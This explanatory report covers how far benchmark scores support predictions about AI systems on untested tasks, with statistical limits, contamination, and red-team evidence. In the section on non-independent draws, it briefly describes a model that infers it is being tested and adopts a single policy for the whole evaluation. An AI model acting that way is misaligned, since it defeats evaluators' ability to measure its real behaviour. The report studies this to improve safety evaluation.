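# Assessing AI systems on unseen tasks, and whether abstractions can help

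## Tests, capabilities and unseen tasks

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it problems and scoring how it handles them. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a product, companies to decide what to buy, and regulators to judge risk. Few of these people care about the test problems themselves. For example, a law firm that looks up a language model's score on bar-exam questions wants to know how the model will handle next month's contracts. Nobody has tested the model on those contracts, so the firm has to infer from scores on tested tasks whether it will succeed on an untested one.

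Inferring how an AI system will perform on an unseen task from its test results is harder to justify than it looks. One proposal for justifying the inference is to carry results across using abstractions, which are descriptions that keep a few features of a task and drop the rest. Whether this can work depends on what the tests measured and in what way the new task is new, and researchers use the words for both rather loosely.

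### Tasks, scores and capabilities

A task is a kind of problem with a goal and a way to judge success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the specification of a problem, typically a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) separates the task, which sets the criteria for success, from the environment, which contains the objects a system can act on and the rules those objects follow. For example, delivering a box of medicine in two hospitals with different corridors is the same task in two environments.

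An instance is one concrete case of a task, such as one contract or one delivery. A benchmark is a fixed collection of instances with a scoring rule. The meaning of "task" varies between sources. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses it for a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, which is an instance in the sense used here. A benchmark advertised as having 500 tasks may therefore contain 500 instances of one task.

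Performance is a system's observed score on particular instances under particular conditions. Most score tables omit some of these conditions. Carro and colleagues list how the evaluator accesses the system, the system's settings, its auxiliary tools, its limits on text or queries, and the hardware. For agents, which are systems that act over many steps, the largest of these conditions is usually the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a format for acting. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A customer who uses the model with a different harness is therefore not using the system that was tested.

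A model's score also depends on the scoring rule. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was scored as failing a task in one customer-service benchmark because it found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the user a better result than the expected answer would have.

A capability is what a system can bring about across a range of conditions, and evaluators have to infer it from performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not rule it out. The argument goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording confuses her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot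 answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". The definition excludes lucky hits and memorised answers. But it doesn't specify which conditions are appropriate, and that is most of what the user wants to know about an untested task.

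The idea that evaluators should assess a system's abilities, and not just its scores, is older than today's language models. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, recommended task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a machine does the job it was built for, while ability-oriented evaluation describes its cognitive abilities. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, recast this as a contrast between performance and capability, arguing that an evaluator who tests a system on a set of mazes should report something like its maze-solving ability instead of its raw score. Meertens and colleagues doubt that specialised and general systems can be separated so neatly, since many specialised machines work in changing surroundings and need general abilities to do a narrow job.

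Most of the evidence comes from black-box assessment, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. For some algorithms, evaluators can instead work out what the program will do from the program itself. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of draughts, which Jonathan Schaeffer solved completely. Hernández-Orallo argues that as systems become more complex and less predictable, this inspection becomes difficult or impossible, so evaluators observe behaviour instead and normally average the results.

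### The tested mix and the mix of use

The average needs a formula, because the weights in it do a lot of quiet work. Write r(μ) for the expected score of a system on an instance μ, between 0 and 1. It is an expected score because the same system may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Let P be the test distribution, the mix of tasks from which the makers of the benchmark drew their instances, and let Q be the distribution of use, the mix that a particular user will bring. In a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo's notation, the two averages are:

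S(P) = Σ P(μ) · r(μ)

S(Q) = Σ Q(μ) · r(μ)

A benchmark average estimates S(P). The user wants S(Q). Subtracting one from the other gives

S(Q) − S(P) = Σ [Q(μ) − P(μ)] · r(μ)

which is zero if the two mixes agree, or if the system does equally well on everything. Otherwise only luck makes it zero.

Suppose a benchmark consists of 80% programming and 20% scheduling, and an office assistant scores 0.9 on the programming and 0.5 on the scheduling. Its average is 0.82. An office then uses it for 10% programming, 60% scheduling and 30% contract review, which isn't in the benchmark. Programming and scheduling contribute 0.39 to the office's average, and contract review contributes anything from 0 to 0.3. S(Q) therefore lies between 0.39 and 0.69, well below 0.82 even in the best case. If the benchmark's makers publish separate scores for each kind of task, the office can correct for the different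 proportions itself, but it can't work out the contract review score by reweighting the others.

Averaging is only one way to combine results. Hernández-Orallo also considers the worst case, which is the lowest expected score on any problem in the set and is often closer to what a safety regulator needs. He criticises researchers who pick the problems for testing their own method, because their selection may be so favourable that the "average" is really a best case.

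The difference between P and Q in practice can be partly measured. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 test items. The researchers used a language model to match a sample of the items to the US government's catalogue of occupations. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model on about nine in ten. The test items cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the matched items and legal work for 0.3%, although the same group estimates that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

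Employment is an imperfect measure of AI use, because programmers may well hand more of their work to AI agents than managers do. Wang and colleagues also grant that software skill can help in other fields. The figures still show that P is far from one reasonable candidate for Q. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark makers, for convenience, favour fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check.

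### Five senses of "unseen"

In this report, an unseen task is one on which nobody has assessed the system and which the test distribution does not represent. In machine-learning papers, "unseen" usually means absent from the training data. A task can meet either definition without meeting the other. A model may have been trained on a million contracts, for example, although no benchmark includes one. Some benchmark questions may also have been in the training data. Several experiments below define novelty by the training data because the researchers controlled the training. An outside evaluator seldom knows what data a commercial model was trained on, and can therefore only identify what is new to the tests.

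The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance from the tested mix, such as another exam question of the same sort from the same source. A benchmark average is most useful here, because only the instance is unseen and the task is familiar. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, the success rate over the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because the benchmark could have included other questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chose between such a pair by rank would have been relying on which questions the benchmark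 included.

Even with P and Q equal, an average score doesn't show how failures are distributed. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and judgements on whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same question, but more from question to question, than their results on the logic problems. The difference matters to anyone who needs the same job done every day. In the simplest case, given in Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

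P gives a new kind of task no weight, as with the contract review in the office example. S(P) then contains no term for that task, so the average supports a prediction about it only with a further assumption, such as that the new task draws on the same abilities as the tested ones. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, states that performance on a specific task is the right measure if and only if handling that task, as initially specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. He explains that intuition misleads here because a person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, so their skill is evidence about much else they can do, whereas a chess program can reach the same skill in a way that leaves it unable to do anything but play chess.

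A new combination of familiar parts is harder to classify, because a model may score well on each part separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives an exact definition, in which a test item consists of a pair of primitives and a composition rule. Every primitive and every rule in the test must have occurred in training, but none of the pairs may have. A model that has learned "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" must then carry out "jump twice and turn left". *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses a finer scale, with strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. The test may repeat an operation from training, chain several of them, mix familiar operations with unfamiliar ones, or use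 only unfamiliar ones.

When a task combines several skills, a high benchmark average is evidence that the system has those skills, but little evidence that it can pass the result of one step to the next in a usable form. Testers also cannot try every combination, since twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, even ignoring order.

There is some evidence that combining known skills differs from acquiring new ones. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), experimenters trained models on composed problems about search trees and graphs, two ways of organising data. The models still benefited from this training when the experimenters changed the shape of the trees or the rule for linking points in a graph, though the size of the benefit depended on the structure's difficulty. Performance improved only modestly on problems that required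 further skills, such as calculating in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal tree problem. At least for these mathematical problems, then, testing the component skills is more useful for predicting performance on new combinations of them than on tasks that require an untested skill.

Some unseen tasks are harder than any in the test. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, gives every problem in a family a complexity number, trains a model only on problems up to some threshold and tests it on problems above it. An evaluator faces a similar gap when a system has been tested only up to some level of difficulty and will be used on harder tasks. A task can be harder simply because it is longer. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a ten-step job about 90% of the time and a hundred-step job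 about 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some systems notice and repair their own, so actual completion rates may be higher or lower.

An average score pools easy and hard items, so it does not show where performance starts to fall as difficulty rises. It can also fail to separate systems near the top of the scale. Burden notes that two test-takers who score 99% may have quite different capabilities if the test discriminates poorly among high performers. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes how language models commonly solve small instances of a task but struggle as the task gets longer. The remedy it studies is training the harness to compose what the model can already do. One experiment trains on texts of up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and evaluates on texts of up to four million. A model's measured success on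 longer tasks may therefore depend partly on its harness.

The last case is a goal or environment that a user brings after deployment. It may be new in any of the ways above, often in several at once. It differs from the other cases because the evaluators fixed P before this user's Q existed, so they could not have matched the two. A benchmark average may still be a fair guide if the user resembles the people the testers had in mind, but the user cannot tell from the average whether that is so.

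### Verification and user-driven assessment

Engineers have a mature method for showing that a machine is safe, called verification, but it requires knowing the task in advance. A designer specifies what the system must and must not do, then checks by proof or experiment that the system meets the specification. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a tutorial by Srivastava and Verma at the 2025 AAAI conference, gives a typical example from the literature on vehicle control, in which a car's velocity must always stay between 0 and 20 and must be 0 when the car reaches its end point. The check needs the control program, a model of the car's surroundings and the property that has to hold.

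*Safety Beyond Verification* (Srivastava and Fainekos, 2024) argues that this procedure no longer has a sound basis for "taskable" systems, which try to achieve whatever task their user has in mind. The designer does not know the user's objectives, let alone the behaviour that will achieve them. There is also no finished control program to check, because the code that exists at design time governs how the system computes, and the system works out its actual movements later, for a particular goal in a particular place.

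Srivastava and Fainekos give the example of a delivery robot in a hospital. Its manufacturer can verify limits on speed and acceleration, which they consider necessary. The hospital is also concerned about whether the robot could take critical medication to the wrong room, and whether staff could rely on it to deliver a life-saving drug in an emergency. The answers depend on the wards, the orders and the people in the corridor that day. Suppose the manufacturer reports that 98% of trial deliveries in its own building succeeded. That figure is an S(P), but the Q for a nurse with an urgent order contains only one delivery.

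Conventional verification checks whether an implementation meets its designer's specification, given assumptions about the environment. Assessment, as Srivastava and Fainekos use the word, determines whether a particular user can safely use the system for the task and environment they have in mind. Srivastava and Verma name four places where things can go wrong between what a user wants and what the system does. In the robot's case, the nurse may ask for something other than what she means, the software may turn her request into the wrong formal objective, the plan it computes may serve that objective badly, or a sound plan may fail because the lift is out of order.

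Srivastava and Fainekos also point to a safeguard that people rarely think of as testing. A driver who feels an odd vibration when braking can have the car checked at a local garage, because cars of one model are much alike and have a finite number of parts. Few machines are like one that has adapted to a particular household or hospital ward, so what an engineer learns from it may not apply to the next. After an update, a user may not know whether the machine can still do the tasks it did before, and repeating the whole assessment each time would be wasteful.

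I think the contrast with verification is more a matter of degree than the tutorial's slides imply with their slogan, "The designer is out of the loop!"

A manufacturer can limit what users may ask a system to do. A robot that accepts only orders between forty listed rooms is close to an ordinary machine, and a designer could verify a good deal about it. Bieger and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2016. They proposed finding the range of situations in which a system behaves to specification and trying to keep it there. Where that is impossible or unwanted, they hoped the system would at least degrade gracefully. But a restricted robot does less, and people buy general-purpose systems because they want them to do more.

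From 25 to 30 January 2026, researchers in AI and in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, discussed the problem at a seminar in Germany, Schloss Dagstuhl's *User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems*. YooJung Choi, Fainekos, Srivastava and Hazem Torfah set eight questions for it. Three are technical:

- Are there well-founded algorithms for identifying the limits and capabilities of a system that learns?
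- Can users state their objectives, and their demands for fairness and safety, without the usual errors and omissions?
- How can anyone check compliance with those demands efficiently, on the fly, for new tasks and environments?

Two more questions concern design: what protocols and interfaces new systems should provide so that people can assess them after deployment, and how assessing robots and other embodied systems differs from assessing pure software. The remaining three concern the people involved: when a non-expert needs to assess a system at all, which ethical considerations apply, and how changes in regulation might affect the methods. The organisers described the assessment of adaptive systems as a pressing problem that had received relatively little research.

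## What a finite set of tests can establish

Anyone who predicts a system's performance in use from its test scores assumes that the tested tasks are a good proxy for the real ones, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Spelled out in full, the inference needs four premises:

1. The test instances are independent random draws from some mix of tasks.
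2. The system will meet the same mix in use.
3. The developer kept the test instances out of the training data.
4. The property of interest shows up in the behaviour that random draws sample.

If all four are true, the inference is strong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, 738 test instances are enough to estimate a system's average score to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The number is the same for a spam filter and the largest language model because, as Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, the guarantee requires only random sampling and no assumption about the model.

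### Trials in which nothing happens

Even with every premise in place, a finite test leaves room for rare events. Safety evaluators meet this limit often, because they try to make a system do something dangerous and hope that it never does. Suppose the system goes through n independent trials without once showing the behaviour. If the true rate is p, the probability of such a clean series is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

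p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is approximately 3/n, or about 1% for n = 300. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the formal bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A series of 300 clean trials is therefore good evidence against a rate above 1%, but not against much lower rates. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.1% would not appear in about 74% of such series, yet it would occur about a thousand times in a million similar requests. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials.

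The usual formula for a margin of error fails here. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve, and it calculates the width of the interval from the spread in the observed results. If every trial has the same result, the spread is zero, and the formula gives an interval of zero width, such as 0% to 0%, whether there were ten trials or ten thousand. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against such intervals for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred test items.

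*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, written by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats the question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a safety threshold for how often the system does the dangerous thing, runs n independent trials and counts the trials in which it does. The evaluator may conclude that the true rate is below the threshold only if a count that low would be improbable with a true rate at the threshold. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, 299 trials are enough if the system never does the dangerous thing, but 473 are needed if it does so once.

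An evaluator also has to consider the test's power, which is the chance that it clears a system whose true success rate is below the threshold. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, well under the 1% threshold, will still succeed at least once in about a quarter of 299-trial series and so fail the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves and describe a sequential version of the test. After each trial, the evaluator compares how likely the results so far would be under a low success rate and under a high one, and stops once the ratio passes a limit fixed in advance. When the capability is absent, this version gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

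Testing many capabilities further increases the number of trials needed. If twenty capabilities are at the threshold and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each one, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by twenty, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported negative findings from too few trials for the thresholds that the evaluations' policy claims implied.

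Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs about a system's harm rate. She compares two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Her example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by 0.77, a small change. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

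A rate is harder to distinguish from half that rate than from zero. If the alternative hypothesis is that the harm never occurs, the same 520 clean prompts multiply the odds on a 0.1% rate by 0.59 instead of 0.77. The general pattern still holds, and Kaur also found it when she audited eight evaluation suites. They were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

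### Draws that are not independent

All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 prompts are ten scenarios, each worded thirty ways, and the system treats all wordings of a scenario alike. The evaluator then has ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate for new scenarios is 26% instead of 1%. Most benchmarks fall between these extremes, since their makers often write several questions about one document or generate many from one template. NIST warns that some ways of computing benchmark metrics produce invalid estimates of uncertainty or rest on assumptions that evaluators don't recognise.

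The system being tested can also make its answers depend on one another. Kaur considers a model that infers it is under test and then adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation, so every answer depends on that one decision. Under the data processing inequality, later steps cannot add information about a source, so all the answers together provide no more information about the model's safety than the policy does. A thousand more prompts from the same session would therefore add very little.

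### The mix met in use

If a benchmark contains no contracts, a law firm can't reweight its results to reflect contract work. A milder and probably more common problem is that the tests include a situation, but only rarely. Vishal Srivastava (not the Srivastava who worked on taskable systems) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

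Let t be the share of snowy drives in the tests and u their share in use. Imagine two cars that behave identically on clear roads, while in snow their average losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by d. With probability (1 − t)^n, none of n random test drives has any snow, and the results are then the same for both cars. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that for every method of estimating the loss in use from such tests, there is a car for which the expected error is at least

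(u · d / 4) · (1 − t)^n

If t = 0.1%, u = 100%, d = 0.5 and n = 300, the error is at least 0.09, however the 300 drives are analysed. The tester needs about 3,000 random drives for a 95% chance of sampling snow at least once, just as they would to observe a behaviour with a rate of 0.1%. Even then, a single snowy drive would be little evidence of how the car handles snow.

The bound assumes that the tester draws tests at random and knows nothing about the buyer. A tester who knows that the car is going to a snowy region can test it in snow. Wu and colleagues study testers who have this kind of knowledge, in their case knowing the family of tasks beforehand. They define a capability as a summary of how a model behaves across that whole family, such as the list of its average scores in each environment or the worst of those averages, and ask how many tests it takes to estimate all the averages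 at once.

Suppose a robot will work in m hospital wards and the evaluator wants to estimate its average performance in each ward to within α. If the wards have nothing in common, the number of tests needed grows as m/α². Wu and colleagues prove this with an artificial family of environments, each consisting of a single, different question. The model's error rate on each question is randomly set slightly above or slightly below one half, so results in one environment don't help predict results in the others. For forty wards and an α of five percentage points, m/α² is 16,000, ignoring constants. A regulator who only wants to know the worst ward's average needs just as many tests, because any ward might be the worst.

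Overlap between the environments makes it cheaper. The evaluator can draw all the tests from one mix P and reuse every result for every ward. To estimate the average under a ward's own mix Qᵢ, the evaluator multiplies each score by Qᵢ(μ)/P(μ), so that an instance twice as common in the ward as in the tests counts double. This method, importance weighting, gives the right average in expectation. Its weakness is that large weights make the estimate unstable, since a few heavily weighted results can dominate it. The chi-squared divergence measures how uneven the weights are:

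χ²(Qᵢ‖P) = Σ P(μ) · [Qᵢ(μ)/P(μ) − 1]²

The largest divergence among the wards depends on P, and the chi-squared radius V is the smallest value the evaluator can give it by choosing P. Wu and colleagues show that on the order of (1 + V) · log(m/δ) / α² tests are enough to estimate all m averages, where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

If one ward orders only medicine and another only linen, the best P is half medicine and half linen, V is 1, and the factor 1 + V is 2, the same as for testing each ward separately. If the first ward's orders are instead 80% medicine and 20% linen, and the second's are the reverse, V falls to 0.36 and the factor to 1.36. The reduction in tests is much larger with many environments. In one construction in the proofs, each environment uses a different half of a common pool of items, every weight is 0 or 2, and V is at most 1 however many environments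 there are. The number of tests then grows only with log m. Wu and colleagues prove that no evaluator can avoid this slow growth, even by choosing each test based on earlier results.

They also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that the dependence on V is real and not a weakness of the method. The proof assumes an overlap condition, which is that no environment puts vastly more weight than the tests do on situations that are extremely rare in the tests. Whether the bound holds without this condition is an open problem. The condition rules out cases such as a ward that matches the test mix except for one kind of emergency, which makes up one in a thousand of the ward's orders and one in a billion of the tests. The chi-squared divergence is then at least 250, so the number of tests calculated from V is huge. Yet the emergency can shift the ward's average by at most 0.001, and an evaluator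 interested in averages could ignore it. For a hospital, however, that emergency may be the reason for testing the robot at all, and an average is then the wrong thing to estimate.

The result extends to infinitely many environments if a finite set of representatives comes close enough to all of them, but not to environments the evaluator has not thought of. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the task family, and importance weighting requires P to assign nonzero probability to every task that occurs in any Qᵢ, because a task missing from P would have infinite weight.

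### Test items in the training data

A model may score well on a test by recalling its training data. Developers train language models on much of the internet, where many benchmarks and their sources are public, so a model may have already seen the test questions. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) lists ways this contamination can happen. Crawlers may pick up a published test, or a developer may log the questions that evaluators send through a commercial interface. Larger models often write training data for smaller ones and can pass on test material. Even a secret test set may leak through a break-in, or gradually through repeated use.

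Researchers have tried encrypting test sets, planting marker strings in them and searching the training data for matching phrases, though these searches often miss rephrased questions. Talwar asks what an evaluator can conclude if none of this has worked. In his model, the developer and the evaluator hold the same n labelled examples, and the developer may have used them in any way. The evaluator sees only the system's outputs on those examples and has to estimate its average score in use.

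Two systems can both answer every test item correctly even if, on all other inputs, one is always right and the other always wrong. Their outputs on the test are identical, so the evaluator must give both the same estimate. If the test items make up 30% of what users ask, the true scores are 100% and 30%, and the estimate is wrong by at least 35 percentage points for one of the systems. The error can approach zero only if the test items come to cover nearly everything users ask.

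Talwar calls a distribution amenable if the share of use outside the k most used inputs falls to zero as k grows. He proves that a system can be evaluated from its outputs on possibly leaked test items if and only if the distribution is amenable. Any distribution over finite texts meets this condition, but the number of test items needed in practice depends on how quickly the share falls. If a million contracts were equally likely, evaluation would require something like a million test items.

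Where the remaining share does fall quickly, the evaluator can score the inputs whose outputs are known, count every other input as a failure, and still come close to the true score. This takes many more examples than a fresh test does: for an accuracy of α, the number grows roughly as k/α² rather than 1/α². The extra factor arises because a developer who has seen the sample can place errors on inputs that happen to be rarer in the sample than in use. Talwar also shows that the evaluator does not have to assume amenability. The evaluator can estimate from the sample how concentrated the distribution is, then compute upper and lower limits on the score. These limits are valid for any distribution, but they are wide when use is spread over many inputs.

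In some real uses, a small share of the possible inputs accounts for most of what a system handles. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit posts, the 1,000 most common words made up nearly three quarters of the total, and the 10,000 most common made up nearly 93%. A developer of English text-to-speech software could therefore test those words directly. Talwar also describes a transit agency's chatbot, whose users will often ask what a monthly pass costs. That question surely occurs in the training data, but an evaluator who removed it from the test for fear of contamination would lose one of the questions the chatbot most needs to answer correctly.

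His evidence on general-purpose chatbots is weaker. He cites a finding that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall under one of 66 "tasks", but these are categories, and prompts in the same category can differ a lot. Testing one prompt per category would work only if the system did equally well on every prompt in it, which someone would have to show.

Extra queries can help, even if nobody has labelled the new inputs with correct answers. But a system that answers the labelled items correctly and follows a consistent rule elsewhere may have memorised those items and be following the wrong rule, so checking for these two properties is not enough. Talwar's solution uses self-correctors, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced in the early 1990s for testing computer programs.

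Suppose the correct rule multiplies a number by a fixed constant, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, and the leaked test contains the number 12. The evaluator picks a random number r, asks the system for its answers at r and 12 + r, and subtracts the first from the second. If the system follows the rule, the difference equals the answer at 12. Memorising that answer doesn't help, because the evaluator never asks for it. After repeating this with other values of r, the evaluator takes the majority result as the corrected answer. The evaluator then measures how often the corrected answers match the known labels and how often, on fresh inputs, the system's direct answers differ from its corrected ones. Together these two rates bound the system's true score, and the bound is tight if the system nearly follows some rule that multiplies by a fixed constant.

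The method needs a known family of rules with the right algebraic structure, and enough labelled examples to identify the correct rule. Talwar gives such results for simple functions of bit strings, but nobody has a self-corrector for reviewing contracts. The most similar practical technique he mentions is shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions, which significantly lowered the scores of several models.

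Contamination distorts the ranking of systems less than it distorts their scores. Image-recognition systems scored noticeably lower on new test images collected by the original procedure, but their ranking barely changed. An old benchmark may therefore be good enough for a buyer choosing between two products, but a hospital can't rely on it to estimate how often a product fails.

### Properties that samples can miss

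Random samples can reveal a system's average performance, but not that it never fails or that it cannot do a task. People make "never fails" claims about rule-like abilities such as arithmetic, where a system that has learned the rule should be right every time. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests cannot in general support such claims, even for very simple systems.

Their proof concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that map a string of bits to a single bit. An output of 1 means that the system fails on that input. A system that adds two 32-bit numbers takes 64 bits of input, so it has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the system never fails or fails on one unbroken run of 2M + 1 inputs, placed at random. If the evaluator makes T queries, and T · (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs,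 the queries miss the run at least three quarters of the time. When they do, the evaluator sees no failures, just as if the system never failed, and any estimate of the number of failures is wrong by more than M in one of the two cases.

For the 64-bit example, a billion tests cannot determine the number of failing inputs to within 2.3 billion. The system need not be complicated for this limit to apply. A circuit that checks whether a number lies between two limits is small, with a number of gates proportional to the number of bits, and the theorem holds even when the evaluator makes far more queries than the circuit has gates.

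Despite this result, tests can still put a low limit on the average failure rate. The undetected run in this example covers about one question in four billion. If users' questions are uniformly random, the evaluator can say with confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a billion. But the evaluator cannot say that the system has no failures, or that users will not ask the questions that trigger them more often than chance would predict. Whether this matters depends on the use. Such a failure rate is acceptable for a customer adding up invoices, but an attacker who finds the run can trigger a failure every time.

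It is also hard to show that a system cannot do something, because how often a behaviour appears depends partly on how hard the evaluator tries to bring it out. A measured harm rate, like any score, depends on the test conditions, which Kaur says include the assumed attacker. A series of failures may therefore only show that these particular prompts didn't work. After release, someone may also give the model better tools or a better harness. For this reason, *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, accepts arguments from inability as conservative only where the developer shows a large margin of safety. Its example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone builds around it.

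### Worst cases and the assumptions that exclude them

Practitioners may object that most of these are worst-case results. No developer hides a run of failures at a random place among the additions, or trains a model to be perfect on the test and always wrong elsewhere. Talwar describes the developer in his main negative result as very adversarial. The fresh tests of image-recognition systems support the objection, since they ranked the systems in much the same order as the benchmark that had been reused for years.

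This objection is fair against the results on circuits and leaked test items. It doesn't affect the bound for zero successes, which applies to every system with the given failure rate, however the system came about. It also does little to weaken the snow example, because a situation can be rare in the tests and common in use without anyone intending it. Even where the objection applies, the tests alone are not enough, because an evaluator who rules out the worst case is making a further assumption about the system. The evaluator should be able to state that assumption and give evidence for it.

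A few tests can establish a lot if the evaluator already knows enough about how the system can go wrong. Wu and colleagues consider parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions of a string is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If an evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, a system that computes the wrong one has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty random tests, so passing them nearly proves that the system is correct on every string. Evaluators have no comparable knowledge about language models, and Wu and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that their impossibility result extends to neural networks.

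Evaluators can also learn more from each test by aiming it better. Kaur compares a passive benchmark with a skilled attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One failure of that attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The percentages are illustrative. If the attack also succeeded against 90% of safe systems, its failure would provide no evidence of safety, so a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test. To check that an attack separates safe systems from unsafe ones, the evaluator must already have systems known to be safe and unsafe to try it on.

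Access to a system's internals can replace some of the missing assumptions. If a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, can detect when the system has entered the dangerous mode, the evaluator does not have to wait for a bad output. Srivastava calculates that (18/γ²ρ²) · ln(12/η) samples are enough to estimate the risk to within an error of ρ, where η is the probability of missing that target and γ is the quality of the probe, with 1 for a perfect one. With γ = 0.8 and both ρ and η at 0.05, this comes to about 62,000 samples. Halving γ quadruples the number.

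In this calculation the evaluator can sample from actual use, but the black-box evaluator in the same analysis isn't allowed to, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the system. An evaluator who could score the system's ordinary outputs on a random sample from use would need only the 738 instances given by Hoeffding's inequality. On these figures, a probe is worth using mainly where nobody can score the outputs reliably.

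Srivastava also recommends monitoring systems after deployment, which samples the mix of tasks that users actually bring, but only once those users are exposed to the failures. For some tasks, the system can supply the missing evidence. Talwar gives the example of a model that proves mathematical theorems and writes each proof in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The user can then verify the proof instead of predicting from past scores whether it is correct.

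## Why more capable systems are harder to assess

The sample sizes in the previous section apply equally to weak and strong systems, but strong systems are harder to assess in practice. They score near the maximum on existing tests, and they take on tasks so long that an evaluator can run only a few trials. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

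### Tests that reach their ceiling

When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Japanese news site ASCII.jp reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% (*OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*). The benchmark's makers had corrected faulty problems in the meantime, which may explain some of the rise.

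As Burden noted, a test can fail to separate systems near the top of its scale. Suppose one system fails 2% of the items of some kind and another fails 0.2%. Although the second fails a tenth as often, both will get a perfect score on a 50-item test about a third of the time. A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder the items could have been before the system failed. ASCII.jp reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber capability. A regulator can't tell from that score what else the model can do.

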